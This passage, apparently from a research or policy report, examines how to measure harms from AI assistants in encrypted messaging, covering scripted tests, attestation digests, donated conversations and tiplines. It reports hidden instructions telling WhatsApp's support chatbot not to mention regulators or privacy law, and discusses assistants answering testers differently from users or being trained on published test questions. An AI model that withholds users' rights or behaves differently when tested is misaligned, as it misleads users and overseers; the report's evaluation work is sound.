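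Version drift, meaning changes to the assistant over time, affects every scripted test. Testers can partly address it by asking the same set of questions every week. If the share of bad answers jumps, something has changed, even if the company hasn't announced it. Testers should keep some of the questions secret, because a company could train its model on the published ones and raise the score without improving the assistant.

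Tests on a bare model are also poor evidence about a product. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which Meta's Llama gave problematic answers to 43.2% of patients' questions and unsafe ones to 13%. Meta AI adds a system prompt and web search to whichever model it runs, and may add safety classifiers. Any of these could raise or lower these rates.

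Testing only for accuracy can make an assistant look better than it is. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) reports that 62.1% of a chatbot's answers to questions in Nepali were accurate. But only 35.1% of conversations met all the criteria, which also required the answer to be safe, complete enough, up to date and in the language of the question. A test in English would have had no reason to check the language of the answers.

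### Elections: the same rule, different verdicts

Brazil's 2026 election produced an unusual number of tests, because the country's electoral court had banned AI assistants from ranking or recommending candidates. Nascimento (2026), in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, argued that Brazil already had the rule but lacked public tests of whether chatbots obeyed it. ITS Rio, a technology and society institute in Rio de Janeiro, tested seven assistants, including Meta AI, in repeated rounds. It graded them on whether they ranked politicians, the quality of their sources and whether they gave false information. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reported in August that the assistants ranked politicians in 90% of cases in the fourth round.

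Two months later the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university, reached a seemingly opposite result. Caparroz (2026) reports in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* that the assistants FGV tested avoided telling people how to vote, but named President Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. Caparroz adds that this does not indicate a political preference. Lula was the sitting president and led in the polls, which may be enough to explain the order.

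The companies may have changed their assistants between August and October. The studies may also have asked different questions or counted different things as a recommendation. For example, one grader might treat a list with Lula at the top as a ranking, while another might not. The full headline of The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) adds that the chatbots then picked one anyway. A grader who stopped reading at the refusal would count such an answer as compliant.

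Longer exchanges help because they give an assistant more chances to abandon an initial refusal. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) describes a study of 18,360 answers from 1,679 conversations, or about 11 answers each. The study covered ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Grok, but not Meta AI.

Checking facts would have missed another fault. The Brazilian Report found that chatbots mostly got the facts of the election right but still cast doubt on the voting machines. Mori (2026) reports in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* that the research centre InternetLab also concluded that assistants had reinforced distrust of the electoral system. Although Brazil's electoral court saw little reason to worry, an answer can weaken trust in an election without containing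 a false sentence, so this harm needs its own definition.

### The missing test of Meta AI in WhatsApp

Tiller's audit and ITS Rio's test rounds both included Meta AI, but ITS Rio doesn't say in its project description whether testers used it through WhatsApp. This matters because Meta can give the assistant different instructions in WhatsApp, on the web and in Incognito Chat while calling it Meta AI in all three. No published study appears to have graded its answers in Incognito Chat.

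Scripted testing faces no technical obstacle. A small team with a few phones could put the same 200 questions to ordinary Meta AI and to Incognito Chat in the same week, 20 times each, and compare how often each service gives dangerous answers. If the rates were equal, Meta's findings from the chats it can read would be better evidence about the ones it can't. If the rates differed, a regulator would know not to rely on ordinary Meta AI as a stand-in for Incognito Chat.

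### What a test account misses

The largest gap in scripted testing is that it doesn't measure how often people ask each question. Suppose testers find that the assistant gives a dangerous dose in 2% of its answers to a question about a children's medicine. At that rate, about ten parents a month would get a dangerous answer if 500 asked the question, and about 10,000 would if 500,000 asked it.

Long conversations are hard to imitate. A tester may write 20 messages, while someone who can't sleep may write 200 and keep returning to the same fear. In Incognito Chat, the phone resends the conversation so far with every message, so researchers could in principle load a prepared history of 200 messages and test only the next reply. They would probably need Meta's cooperation, since the service accepts requests only from genuine WhatsApp apps.

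A new account can also get different answers from an old one. An assistant may use a person's location, earlier chats or stated preferences, and companies often test new versions on a fraction of users. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) describes a study by the campaign group Eko that reported personalised answers about the election in Brazil. Provider-blind chat can make testing easier. Incognito Chat keeps nothing between sessions, so a researcher's new conversation starts from the same blank state as anyone else's. Side Chat doesn't have that advantage because it reads a user's existing messages.

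A company could also recognise testers and treat them better. If it can read an assistant's conversations, it could note which accounts send hundreds of similar medical questions and route them to a more careful model. Incognito Chat's anonymous tokens and outside relay are meant to stop Meta from singling out any user, which would include testers. But the software in the enclave can still read the questions, and it could in theory respond differently to any that look like a test. Testers can reduce that risk by copying the spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences of real messages.

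### Whether testers and users met the same system

Attestation, the evidence a phone receives about the software in an enclave, could help show whether a tester and a user are talking to the same assistant. Meta's white paper states that this evidence covers items such as prompts as well as program code. Each item has its own digest, or fingerprint. If a tester's phone and a user's phone receive the same digest for the system prompt, both conversations ran under the same standing instructions, even though neither person has read them.

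To use the digests, testers would store them with every answer and report results separately for each version. Suppose they grade 10,000 answers in October and find 90 dangerous ones, a rate of 0.9%. The digests show that the system prompt changed on the 19th. Before the change, 30 of 6,000 answers were dangerous (0.5%), and after it, 60 of 4,000 were (1.5%). The monthly average would not have revealed this threefold rise, and without the digests the testers would have had to guess when it began.

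The public log can't replace digests from individual sessions, because it shows which versions Meta has registered, and more than one can be valid at a time. Meta expects to update its language models irregularly and lets their log entries stay valid for months. During an update, it starts new enclaves, redirects traffic to them and then shuts the old ones down, so two people could get different versions within the same hour.

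Testers need the whole set of digests, because changes to components other than the system prompt and the model might also alter an answer. The log has separate sections for the thresholds of what Meta calls integrity checks, for an integrity database and for a list of trending topics. The model's digest may be harder to obtain, because the model runs in its own enclave. The phone checks the orchestrator, the program that receives the question, and the orchestrator checks the model's enclave. The phone may therefore never receive the model's digest directly, in which case Meta would have to pass it on.

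Even when every digest matches, some differences can remain. Web results come from outside the enclave and can change from one minute to the next. A single prompt file, with one digest, could contain separate instructions for Brazil and Germany. Digests also don't show the size of a change, since correcting a comma and deleting every warning about overdoses would each produce an entirely new digest. Nor do they show whether the answers are any good, since they would match even if the assistant gave every parent the same wrong dose.

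### The hidden instructions in WhatsApp's help pages

Hidden text in WhatsApp's help pages let outsiders read some of a chatbot's instructions. Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, noticed it on 8 October 2026 in code that browsers never displayed. Saltman, Redact's founder, says the company then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them.

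One block concerned people who want to delete their WhatsApp account but have lost their phone or number. They can't, because deletion only works from inside the app on the user's main phone. The chatbot was instructed to explain that an inactive account disappears after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The instructions continued: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Under a block on another page, once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court, the chatbot was not to cite privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, even if the user brought them up.

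*WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (The Hacker News, 2026) points out that WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe states that users have the right to complain to a regulator. Most of the 102 blocks were routine, though, and a few protected users, including one instructing the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age.

WhatsApp told the magazine *Wired* that a bug had made the instructions appear in the pages, and that they were meant for its support chatbot, which people reach by messaging WhatsApp Support. A spokesperson said the company wanted such bots to keep to questions about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". That is a reasonable aim for a support bot and may explain the block about lawsuits. It justifies the other block less well, since telling people that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice.

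The support chatbot is a separate product from Meta AI, so the case is not evidence of what Meta AI's system prompt contains. It also does not show what the support chatbot told anyone, because Redact read the instructions and not the answers. Redact has a commercial interest in stories about accounts that are hard to delete, but others can check the wording. The hidden text appears in the Internet Archive's copy of the deletion page from 9 October but not in its copy from 18 October.

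Redact found the problem without reading any chats. A scripted test could have found it only if somebody had thought to pose as someone locked out of an account and ask where to complain. Even then, the tester would have seen a few answers that left out the regulator and might have attributed this to chance. The written instruction shows that the omission was deliberate and applied to everyone in that position. Testers who know about the instruction can next ask the support chatbot the same question about where to complain, in 20 wordings, and count how often it mentions a regulator.

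By 18 October WhatsApp had removed all 102 blocks from the pages. This ended the leak, so outsiders can no longer check whether the chatbot still receives the same instructions.

For Incognito Chat, an inspector could read the system prompt under a confidentiality agreement, if Meta agreed or the law required it. The published digest would make this inspection far more reliable than an ordinary one, because the inspector could compute the digest of the text Meta handed over and compare it with the one in the log. If the two matched, Meta could not have supplied a cleaned-up version. The inspector would also need earlier versions of the prompt, since an instruction might have been in force for three weeks and removed before the visit. A language model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, can't be read this way. Faults that come from training, such as a wrong belief about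 a medicine, will appear only when someone asks the right question.

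## Collecting real conversations from volunteers

Researchers need real conversations to learn what people ask an assistant and how often its answers harm them, because scripted tests can't show either. In an encrypted app, only the participants can share those conversations. Researchers who studied rumours on WhatsApp had the same problem. They first joined groups open to anyone, and later turned to data donation, in which users make an informed choice to give researchers a copy of their own messages.

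### Joining public groups

Some WhatsApp groups admit anyone who has the invitation link. Political parties in India and Brazil used such groups to reach voters, and the links circulated on websites and social media. A researcher who follows a link becomes a member, so the researcher's phone decrypts each new message like any other member's phone.

For *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, Garimella and Eckles (2020) joined more than 5,000 public groups about Indian politics. To find them, they searched Facebook, Twitter and Google for the names of parties, politicians and religious groups, and discarded links unrelated to politics. Between October 2018 and June 2019, a period that included a national election, they collected over five million messages from more than 250,000 users. The messages included 1.6 million images. Three journalists labelled 2,500 of these through an interface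 designed to protect users' privacy.

The journalists labelled 500 random images and the 2,000 most shared. They judged about 13% of the random images and 26% of the popular ones to be misinformation. To keep the popular images from counting too heavily in the overall estimate, the researchers weighted each labelled image by one divided by its chance of selection. They estimated that misinformation made up about 13% of all image shares. But the journalists couldn't reach a verdict on another 42%. If a quarter of those were also false, the figure would be nearly 24%.

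The result also depended on which groups the researchers could find. About 24% belonged to the governing party, the BJP, or to unofficial religious groups that supported it, and only 5% to Congress, the main opposition party. Misinformation made up 8% of the images in BJP groups and 3% in Congress groups, so a different mix of groups would have changed the overall share. WhatsApp has no directory of groups that researchers could use to draw a proper sample. Joining by link bypasses the members' consent, and Garimella and Eckles acknowledge that researchers had no agreed norms for collecting such data.

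They also trained models to recognise false images. Accuracy was as high as 95%, but it fell as low as 55% on images from a different period, when guessing would have scored 50%. A classifier trained on one month's conversations with an assistant would need the same test before anyone relied on it for the next month's.

Resende and colleagues (2019) followed political groups in Brazil through a national truck drivers' strike and a presidential campaign. They found that false images spread widely between groups and across platforms, according to Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), which used political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, cites a Brazilian fact-checking agency that examined the 61 top images and found only 10% of them true. The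 agency checked only these popular images, whereas the Indian figure of 13% misinformation is an estimate for all image shares, so the two figures don't show that Brazil had far more misinformation than India.

Public political groups are also an unusual part of WhatsApp. Surveys cited in *A First Look at COVID-19 Messages on WhatsApp in Pakistan* (2020) found that at least one in six users in India and Brazil belonged to one, so a large majority may not have. *Unraveling WhatsApp group dynamics to understand the threat of misinformation* (Kalogeropoulos and Rossini, 2025) analysed two nationally representative surveys in Brazil and found that people in groups where they had no personal ties to the other members reported more exposure to misinformation. A misinformation rate from public groups is therefore probably too high for WhatsApp as a whole.

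Private chats with an assistant have no public equivalent that researchers could observe. Each chat has one human participant and no invitation link, so researchers have to begin by asking users to donate their conversations.

### Donations from private groups

*WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) describes a tool for donating messages from private WhatsApp groups. Donors link their accounts by scanning a QR code. The tool then collects and anonymises messages from groups but not from one-to-one chats. In pilots with 379 donors in India and 201 in Brazil, the donation rate under random sampling never exceeded 15%. The alternative was quota sampling, in which interviewers keep asking people until they have enough donors from each age group, religion and so on.

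Liu and colleagues used a much larger collection from Uttar Pradesh, an Indian state with over 200 million inhabitants. Surveyors visited ten random villages in each of ten random districts and filled quotas for age, caste and religion. The 3,500 donors chose which groups to share. The tool collected 5.1 million messages from 5,953 groups, covering the two months before the donation and the two months after it. The project anonymised phone numbers, email addresses and faces before storing anything. But only the donors gave consent, and the median group had 104 members.

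Sciences Po Alumni's *Webinar AISD Forum / Misinformation on WhatsApp* (2025), the announcement of a talk by Garimella, is too generous in calling the Uttar Pradesh sample representative. The surveyors visited only villages and didn't try to match the population by gender. Quotas also can't show how the people who refused differed from donors of the same age, caste and religion.

A professional fact-checker labelled all 2,019 items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between October and December 2023. About 20% (401) were misinformation, 111 were hate speech and 116 were propaganda. The 20% applies only to viral items. Messages forwarded five times or more made up 1.4% of the whole collection, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't classify the rest.

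Donated messages also provided early evidence on AI-generated content. Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* examined more than 2,000 viral items from over 1,000 groups in rural India and found very little AI-generated content, mainly images and videos. Garimella and Chauchard's *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (2024) drew on roughly two million messages from their Indian studies. The announcement of the 2025 talk again describes AI-generated content as minimal, but the messages dated from 2023 and 2024, so the finding is out of date.

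It also has little bearing on assistants, because their answers are hard to recognise once somebody has pasted them into a group, and a study of viral items leaves out the answers that nobody forwards.

### Donated chatbot conversations

Chatbot users can often donate their conversations more easily than WhatsApp users, because the company keeps a copy of them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR's right of access, uploaded the files to the researchers' website and answered a survey. Participants had to share their conversations but could leave out other data, such as profile details and uploaded pictures. The files record when each message was written and which model was in use, so researchers can separate the results by model version. The study examined how people's use of ChatGPT evolves rather than how often it harms them.

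The same method should work for ordinary Meta AI but not for Incognito Chat, because Meta has no Incognito conversations to hand over.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined how companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, respond to vulnerable people. Users had donated 553 conversations, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika. The researchers removed role-play unconnected to the user's real identity and conversations that were too short, which left 145. The donated text didn't include each character's settings, so if a character encouraged a user's despair, nobody could tell whether the company's model or the user's own instructions were responsible.

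To get round this, the researchers added 386 conversations from an experiment in which 110 people talked weekly, for four weeks, to a chatbot whose settings were known. These conversations are well documented, unlike the donated chats, but people had them for a study rather than in everyday use.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied conversations from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers recruited participants through social media, public announcements, word of mouth and the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. They obtained usable logs from 19 participants. One log belongs to a user who died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

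The logs can show how a harmful conversation develops over weeks, which is hard to invent for a scripted test. They can't show how common harm is, because all 19 participants reported it. With the participants' permission, testers could use the logs as the prepared histories in tests of long conversations.

### A panel for an assistant in an encrypted chat

To estimate a harm rate, researchers need to select the donors themselves rather than rely on people who come forward. Probability sampling gives everyone in the population a known chance of selection, for example by having a computer dial phone numbers at random. The interviewer asks whether the person uses the assistant, invites users to donate their conversations, and records a few facts about everyone who refuses.

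At the 15% ceiling that Garimella and Chauchard encountered, researchers would have to invite 20,000 users to get 3,000 donors. If one person in three used the assistant, interviewers would have to reach 60,000 people to find that many users. If none of the 3,000 donors had a harmful conversation, the rule of three would put the share of users who had one below 0.1%, provided that donors were typical. Meta could make recruitment much cheaper by having the app show the invitation to a random fraction of users, which wouldn't require Meta to know what any of them had asked.

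Volunteers also have to save the text before the session ends. Closing the app or locking the phone ends an Incognito session, as TechRepublic notes, though users can copy or screenshot an answer before then. Volunteers who save conversations by hand will forget some and skip the embarrassing ones. A screen recorder would capture everything, including notifications and messages from friends.

Researchers also need to collect the pictures that volunteers share with an assistant. Nemani and Garimella warn in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* that studies of text alone can miss much of the political content on WhatsApp in India. Similarly, a text-only study of an assistant that accepts photographs might miss the label of the medicine a parent was asking about.

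Some privacy settings prevent volunteers from donating their conversations. The Mozilla Foundation recommends a WhatsApp setting called Advanced Chat Privacy, which stops people from exporting a conversation and turns off AI features in it. A panel that relied on exports would therefore lose some of its most privacy-conscious members.

Before anything leaves the phone, a small model on the device should replace names, addresses and account numbers with neutral labels, and the donor should be able to check the result. The model must not remove too much. Without a seemingly irrelevant detail such as a child's weight of 11 kg, nobody can judge whether a dose of ibuprofen was safe. The model will also miss some identifying details. If 30,000 conversations each contained one name and the model missed 1% of them, researchers would receive 300 names, so they must still encrypt the conversations,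 let few people read them and delete them by a fixed date.

Conversations with an assistant often involve people who never agreed to take part. A user may describe a sister's pregnancy or a colleague's drinking, and Side Chat would draw on messages that other people wrote. The panel could leave out other people's messages by default and keep only the donor's question and the answer. Graders would then sometimes lack the context to judge an answer, and they should record it as ungradable rather than harmless.

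A flat weekly fee is the safest payment, and donors should receive it even if they didn't use the assistant that week. Paying per conversation would encourage people to chat more than usual, and paying extra for harmful answers would encourage them to provoke some. Donors should also be able to withhold a conversation without losing money. If the tool counts withheld conversations and lets donors label each with a broad topic, such as "health" or "work", researchers will at least know how many are missing and what they were about.

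People may also ask different questions once they know that somebody will read them. The Uttar Pradesh project collected messages from before and after the donation, and a panel could make the same comparison with ordinary Meta AI. Incognito Chat leaves no earlier record to compare with. The effect is probably larger there, because its users chose it to avoid being observed.

Researchers also have to decide in advance how to respond when a conversation suggests that a donor is in danger. If the phone uploads once a week, they may read the conversation six days too late, so donors should know that nobody is watching in real time.

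### WhatsApp's transparency reports as donations

Researchers could collect some of the data through the in-app transparency reports for Private Processing, the system behind Incognito Chat. These reports are off by default, so panel members would have to switch them on when they joined. WABetaInfo, a site that follows unreleased WhatsApp features, noted during development that users would be able to export a report to any other app, so panel members could send theirs to the research team.

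According to Meta's white paper, a report contains the request, the response, the time, the app version, the language setting and attestation evidence for every enclave that processed the data. The evidence should cover the enclave that runs the language model, which the phone doesn't check directly. Researchers could then tell whether a donor and a scripted tester had used the same version of the model.

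It is unclear whether the reports cover Incognito Chat. The white paper lists only summaries and writing suggestions as types of request, but it also states that the reports show the search terms the assistant uses when people chat with it, which suggests that they cover at least some chats. Even if they include Incognito Chat, the text might be missing, because WhatsApp redacts any message that is no longer available when the user creates the report, and Incognito conversations disappear. A researcher could check this in a few minutes by turning on the reports, asking a question in Incognito Chat, locking the phone and exporting the report.

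The attestation evidence also does not seem to prove that a donated conversation is unaltered. The signatures from Cloudflare and AMD authenticate the software and the enclave, but none of the fields Meta lists is a signature on the question and answer. Someone could apparently export a genuine report, change "one spoonful" to "four", and pass it on with every signature still valid.

Meta could fix this by having the enclave sign each question together with its answer, using a key that the attestation report authenticates. Researchers could then detect any later change, but donors who redacted a name would also invalidate the signature unless the enclave signed the text in small pieces. Signing could also endanger the user, because a violent partner who found the file could prove what the user had asked. The enclave should therefore sign only when the user requests it.

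The reports contain personal details too, including the country code of the phone number, the time zone and the name of the conversation. When Private Processing summarises a chat with a friend, that name may be the friend's. A donation tool should remove this name before the report leaves the phone.

### What reluctance does to the measured rate

Even a well-run panel misses the people who decline to take part, and some may decline because they have had a harmful conversation. Suppose 400 of 100,000 users (0.4%) have had one. If 5% of those 400 donate their conversations, compared with 10% of everyone else, researchers receive 20 donations with a harmful conversation and 9,960 without, so they measure a rate of about 0.2%, half the true rate.

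Let k be the likelihood that a person with a harmful conversation donates, divided by the likelihood for anyone else. If the measured rate is m, the true rate is m / (m + k(1 − m)). For rare harms this is very close to m/k.

| People with harmful conversations donate | k | True rate behind a measured 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as often as others | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| Half as often | 0.5 | 0.4% |
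| Equally often | 1 | 0.2% |
| Twice as often | 2 | 0.1% |

With 20 cases among 9,980 donors, chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 0.12% to 0.31%. Ten times as many donors would make that interval much narrower but would not reduce the eightfold range in the table. The losses can also multiply. If people with harmful conversations are half as likely to join, and those who join withhold the harmful conversation half the time, k falls to 0.25.

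The direction of the bias depends on the harm. A parent who never learned that a dose was wrong has no special reason to refuse, so k may be close to 1 for unnoticed errors. Someone who wrote about suicide may well refuse, while someone angry at the company may be keen to take part, especially if the invitation mentions harm, as the recruitment notice for the study of delusional spirals did.

Weighting can correct for measured differences between donors and users as a whole. In post-stratification, researchers divide people into groups, such as by age and main use of the assistant, and weight each group by its share of the user population. Suppose people who use the assistant mainly for health make up 40% of users but only 20% of donors, and their harm rate is 0.5%, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. The unweighted rate is 0.18% and the weighted rate is 0.26%. If there are too many characteristics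 to make a group for every combination, researchers can use raking, in which they adjust the weights to match the population on one characteristic at a time and repeat until all of them fit.

Researchers can also use the recruitment interview to estimate each person's chance of donating, then weight each donor's data by one divided by that chance. Garimella and Eckles used the same calculation for images, but they had set the chances of selection themselves and so didn't have to estimate them.

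None of these methods corrects for reluctance that the interview didn't measure. If people with harmful conversations are half as likely to donate as others in every group, the measured rate in each group is about half the true one. Any weighted average of those rates is then also about half of what it should be.

Researchers can get some evidence about whether reluctant donors differ from willing ones by randomly varying the payment. Suppose that 10% of people donate for a low fee, and 20% of those donors have asked about a sensitive illness. With a higher fee, 20% of people donate, and 25% of those donors have asked about one. Then 30% of the additional donors must have asked, which suggests that reluctant people ask more sensitive questions. Detecting the difference between 20% and 25% would take about 1,100 donors at each fee. For a harm that affects 0.2% of users, the same test would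 take over 100,000, and it still wouldn't cover people who refuse at any price.

Ordinary Meta AI offers a more direct check, because Meta can read all of its conversations. With donors' permission, Meta could grade their ordinary chats and a random sample of all users' chats by the same standard. If the rate were 0.2% among donors and 0.3% overall, k would be about two-thirds. Researchers could start from that value for Incognito Chat, but the true k there may be lower because people who choose a private mode are probably more reluctant to donate.

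## Learning from tiplines and user reports

A tipline is an account to which users forward messages they want checked. It collects only messages that somebody already doubts, whereas a donor panel has to collect thousands of harmless conversations to find a few harmful ones. Anyone can use a tipline without joining a study, and the people who run it see nothing else on the sender's phone. But nobody knows how many similar messages went unreported.

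### How a tipline works

On WhatsApp, a tipline is a phone number. A user who receives a suspicious picture forwards it there like any other message, which gives the operator a readable copy without weakening the encryption. Software compares the picture with earlier submissions. If fact-checkers have already dealt with the claim, the user gets their verdict at once. Otherwise a person checks it and replies later, and the operator stores the message and the verdict for future matches.

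The comparison step is called claim matching. In *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022) matched images by computing a perceptual hash for each one, a string of bits that changes only slightly when somebody resizes the picture or saves it in another format. They treated two images as the same if their hashes differed by fewer than 31 bits. To match text, they used a language model to turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings, even in different languages. Two messages matched if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

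In an earlier test on similar data, the text method had an F1 score of 0.73, and its average for English and Hindi was 0.85. F1 combines the share of proposed matches that are correct with the share of true matches the method finds, and its maximum is 1. A journalist then read three messages from each of the 559 largest groups of matching texts, and in 98% of the groups all three made the same claim. The software therefore rarely grouped different claims together, but this check couldn't show how often it split one claim across several groups.

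Much of what users send to a tipline is useless to a fact-checker. Of the 559 groups, 257 contained a checkable claim, 114 were advertising or spam, and 177 concerned the tipline itself, including messages from users asking when they would get an answer. On average, half of the submissions of a claim arrived within five hours, and 90% within 128 hours. If a fact-checker needs a day to reach a verdict, more than half of the people who ask will usually have to wait for it.

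### The 2019 Indian election

Kazemi and colleagues studied Checkpoint, a tipline that the Indian organisation PROTO ran during the 2019 general election. Meedan, a non-profit technology organisation, supplied the software, and WhatsApp gave technical help. Three of the study's five authors worked at Meedan, which has an interest in showing that tiplines are useful.

Between 1 March and 30 June 2019, the tipline received 157,995 messages, of which 82,676 were unique. The researchers compared them with the messages that Garimella and Eckles had collected from public political groups in the same months.

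| Measure | Images | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Items shared more than 100 times in public groups that also reached the tipline | 67% | 23% |
| Shares in public groups that came after the first tip, for items found in both places | 38.9% | 32% |
| Groups of matching tips that also appeared in public groups | 25% | 93% |

The tipline caught most of the popular images but only 23% of the popular texts. It still did better than ordinary fact-checking, which relies on what is visible on open social media. Published fact-checks matched 12 of 119 popular texts, or 10%. If the 23% refers to the same 119 texts, the tipline caught about 27 of them.

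The tipline also often received popular images before public groups did. Among images that turned up in both places, roughly half appeared in the groups first, but about 80% of the most shared tenth reached the tipline first. These figures leave out images that never reached the tipline, so it did not necessarily have early warning of 80% of all popular images. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the most shared images had already been passing between individuals and small groups before they reached the large public ones.

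This early warning is hard to reconcile with the 38.9%. If an image reaches the tipline first, all of its shares in public groups come after the tip. Half the images and most of the popular ones reached the tipline first, so one would expect well over half of all shares to come after the first tip. A few very popular images that started in the public groups could explain the lower figure, but the study doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

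An earlier version of the study, Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021), *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, stated that the later shares "could have been prevented" with a way to flag images and stop their spread. The published version rightly dropped that wording. The researchers had no record of which tips PROTO had checked or when, and a submitted item may wait days for a verdict or turn out to be true. The 38.9% is therefore the most this tipline could have prevented in those groups, even with instant verdicts and a perfect way to act on them.

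The 25% for images and the 93% for text in the last row aren't comparable. The image figure covers all 23,597 groups of images, many of which probably contain a single picture that one person sent. The text figure covers only the 257 groups with at least five different versions of a checkable claim, and such claims have usually spread widely.

### What this implies for private chats

Three-quarters of the image groups on the tipline had no match in the public political groups. Some of those images must have come from private chats, which researchers at the time could otherwise see only with a donor's help. Others may have come from other apps or from public groups that the researchers hadn't joined.

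But the study can't show what share of the false claims in private chats reached the tipline, because nobody has a list of those claims. The 67% applies to popular images in political groups during an election, when PROTO had advertised the tipline for election rumours, mostly in Hindi and English. A rumour about a cancer cure in a Tamil family group might have been far less likely to reach the tipline. The researchers also knew nothing about the senders beyond an anonymous number, so they couldn't weight the tips to represent WhatsApp users as a whole.

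Tiplines have since become common. Several permanent ones opened in December 2019, and by late 2021 WhatsApp listed 54 fact-checking organisations with accounts on the app. The Spanish organisation Maldita.es found that WhatsApp's label for frequently forwarded messages, which didn't exist during the 2019 study, helped it decide which tips to check first. Kazemi and colleagues knew of no successful tipline run purely for research, and they noticed that many senders followed up when they got no answer. People apparently send tips to get a reply, so a regulator who wants tips about an assistant has to reply to the people who send them.

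### Why assistant answers are harder to catch

Tiplines work mainly because rumours repeat. The most common election claim sent to Checkpoint was that voters missing from the electoral roll should ask for a "challenge vote". It arrived 2,121 times, in 213 versions and five languages, and one fact-check could answer all of them.

Suppose one reader in 1,000 forwards a harmful message to a tipline. A rumour with 10,000 readers will produce about ten tips, and the chance that nobody reports it is about one in 22,000. If an AI assistant gives 2,000 dangerous answers, each read by one person, the tipline will receive about two of them and the rest will go unreported.

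Users may also have less reason to suspect an assistant's answer than a rumour in a family group. The rumour may come from an uncle who is often wrong, and a cousin may object to it. A person who asks an assistant about a dose usually doesn't know the answer, and nobody else is there to object. Tips about assistants will therefore lean towards mistakes that users can see for themselves, such as a wrong football score, and away from those that are most dangerous because they sound right.

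Because an assistant's wording changes from answer to answer, a tipline would have to match answers by meaning, and embeddings can fail at this. "Give 5 ml every six hours" and "give 15 ml every six hours" would probably have very similar embeddings, although one may be safe and the other an overdose. Two answers that recommend the same overdose in different words may fall below the 0.9 threshold. For medical tips, the software should first extract the relevant facts, in this case the medicine, its strength, the child's weight, the amount and the interval, and then compare the dose with the package leaflet. To do this, the tipline has to ask for the user's question as well as the answer.

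The operator should then group the tips by type of failure. For example, 40 tips about 12 medicines may look unrelated until someone notices that the assistant confused milligrams with millilitres in all of them. A single tip can be enough to start an investigation, because researchers can turn it into a scripted test, ask the assistant variations of the question hundreds of times and measure how often it makes the mistake. Tips are most useful as a source of these tests, since they include questions that no tester would have thought of.

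The app could also prompt users to report an answer when they are likely to doubt it. A "check this answer" button could appear below answers about medicines, or when a user writes "are you sure?". This would bring in more reports, but the number would depend on where the button was and how it looked. If reports doubled in the week after a redesign, nobody could tell from the increase whether the assistant had got worse.

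Showing the prompt at random avoids part of that problem. Suppose the app asks the users who received a random 10,000 health answers to share them, whether or not they have doubts. Three hundred agree, and doctors find 12 dangerous answers among them. At least 12 of the 10,000 answers were dangerous, so the estimated lower limit on the rate of dangerous health answers is 0.12%. The true rate could be much higher, because 9,700 answers remain unseen. If the people who agreed were typical, it would be 4%. Few methods that rely on users' goodwill provide even a lower limit.

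Some lessons from rumour tiplines apply directly to user reports about AI assistants. Kazemi and colleagues recommend menus and limits on requests per user to prevent floods of spam. They also warn that users may submit other people's personal information or try to corrupt the data. Checkpoint's software now covers potentially explicit images until a fact-checker chooses to look. People who read tips about suicide or abuse would need similar protection.

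### Estimating how many failures remain unseen

Two incomplete lists of failures can help researchers estimate how many failures are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch more. The share of marked fish in the second catch roughly matches the share of the population they marked.

The following numbers are an illustration. In one month, a tipline finds 400 distinct failures of an assistant, such as "recommends too much ibuprofen for babies under six months". A donor panel finds 250, and 20 failures are on both lists. The tipline therefore found 20 of the panel's 250, or 8%. If it also found 8% of all failures, its 400 are 8% of the total, which must be about 5,000:

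total ≈ (400 × 250) / 20 = 5,000

The two lists together contain 630 distinct failures, so about 4,370 of the estimated 5,000 are on neither list. The estimate is uncertain because only 20 failures appear on both lists. Chapman's standard correction for small overlaps gives a total of about 4,800, with a 95% interval from roughly 2,900 to 6,700.

That interval assumes that failures on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the second. In practice, common and conspicuous failures will tend to be on both. Rumours followed the same pattern in the 2019 data, where images shared more often in public groups were more likely to reach the tipline. The next table shows how this could distort the estimate when the true number of failures is 10,000.

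| Failures | True number | Found by tips | Found by the panel | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 2,000 | 240 | 150 | 18 |
| Subtle | 8,000 | 160 | 100 | 2 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 250 | 20 |

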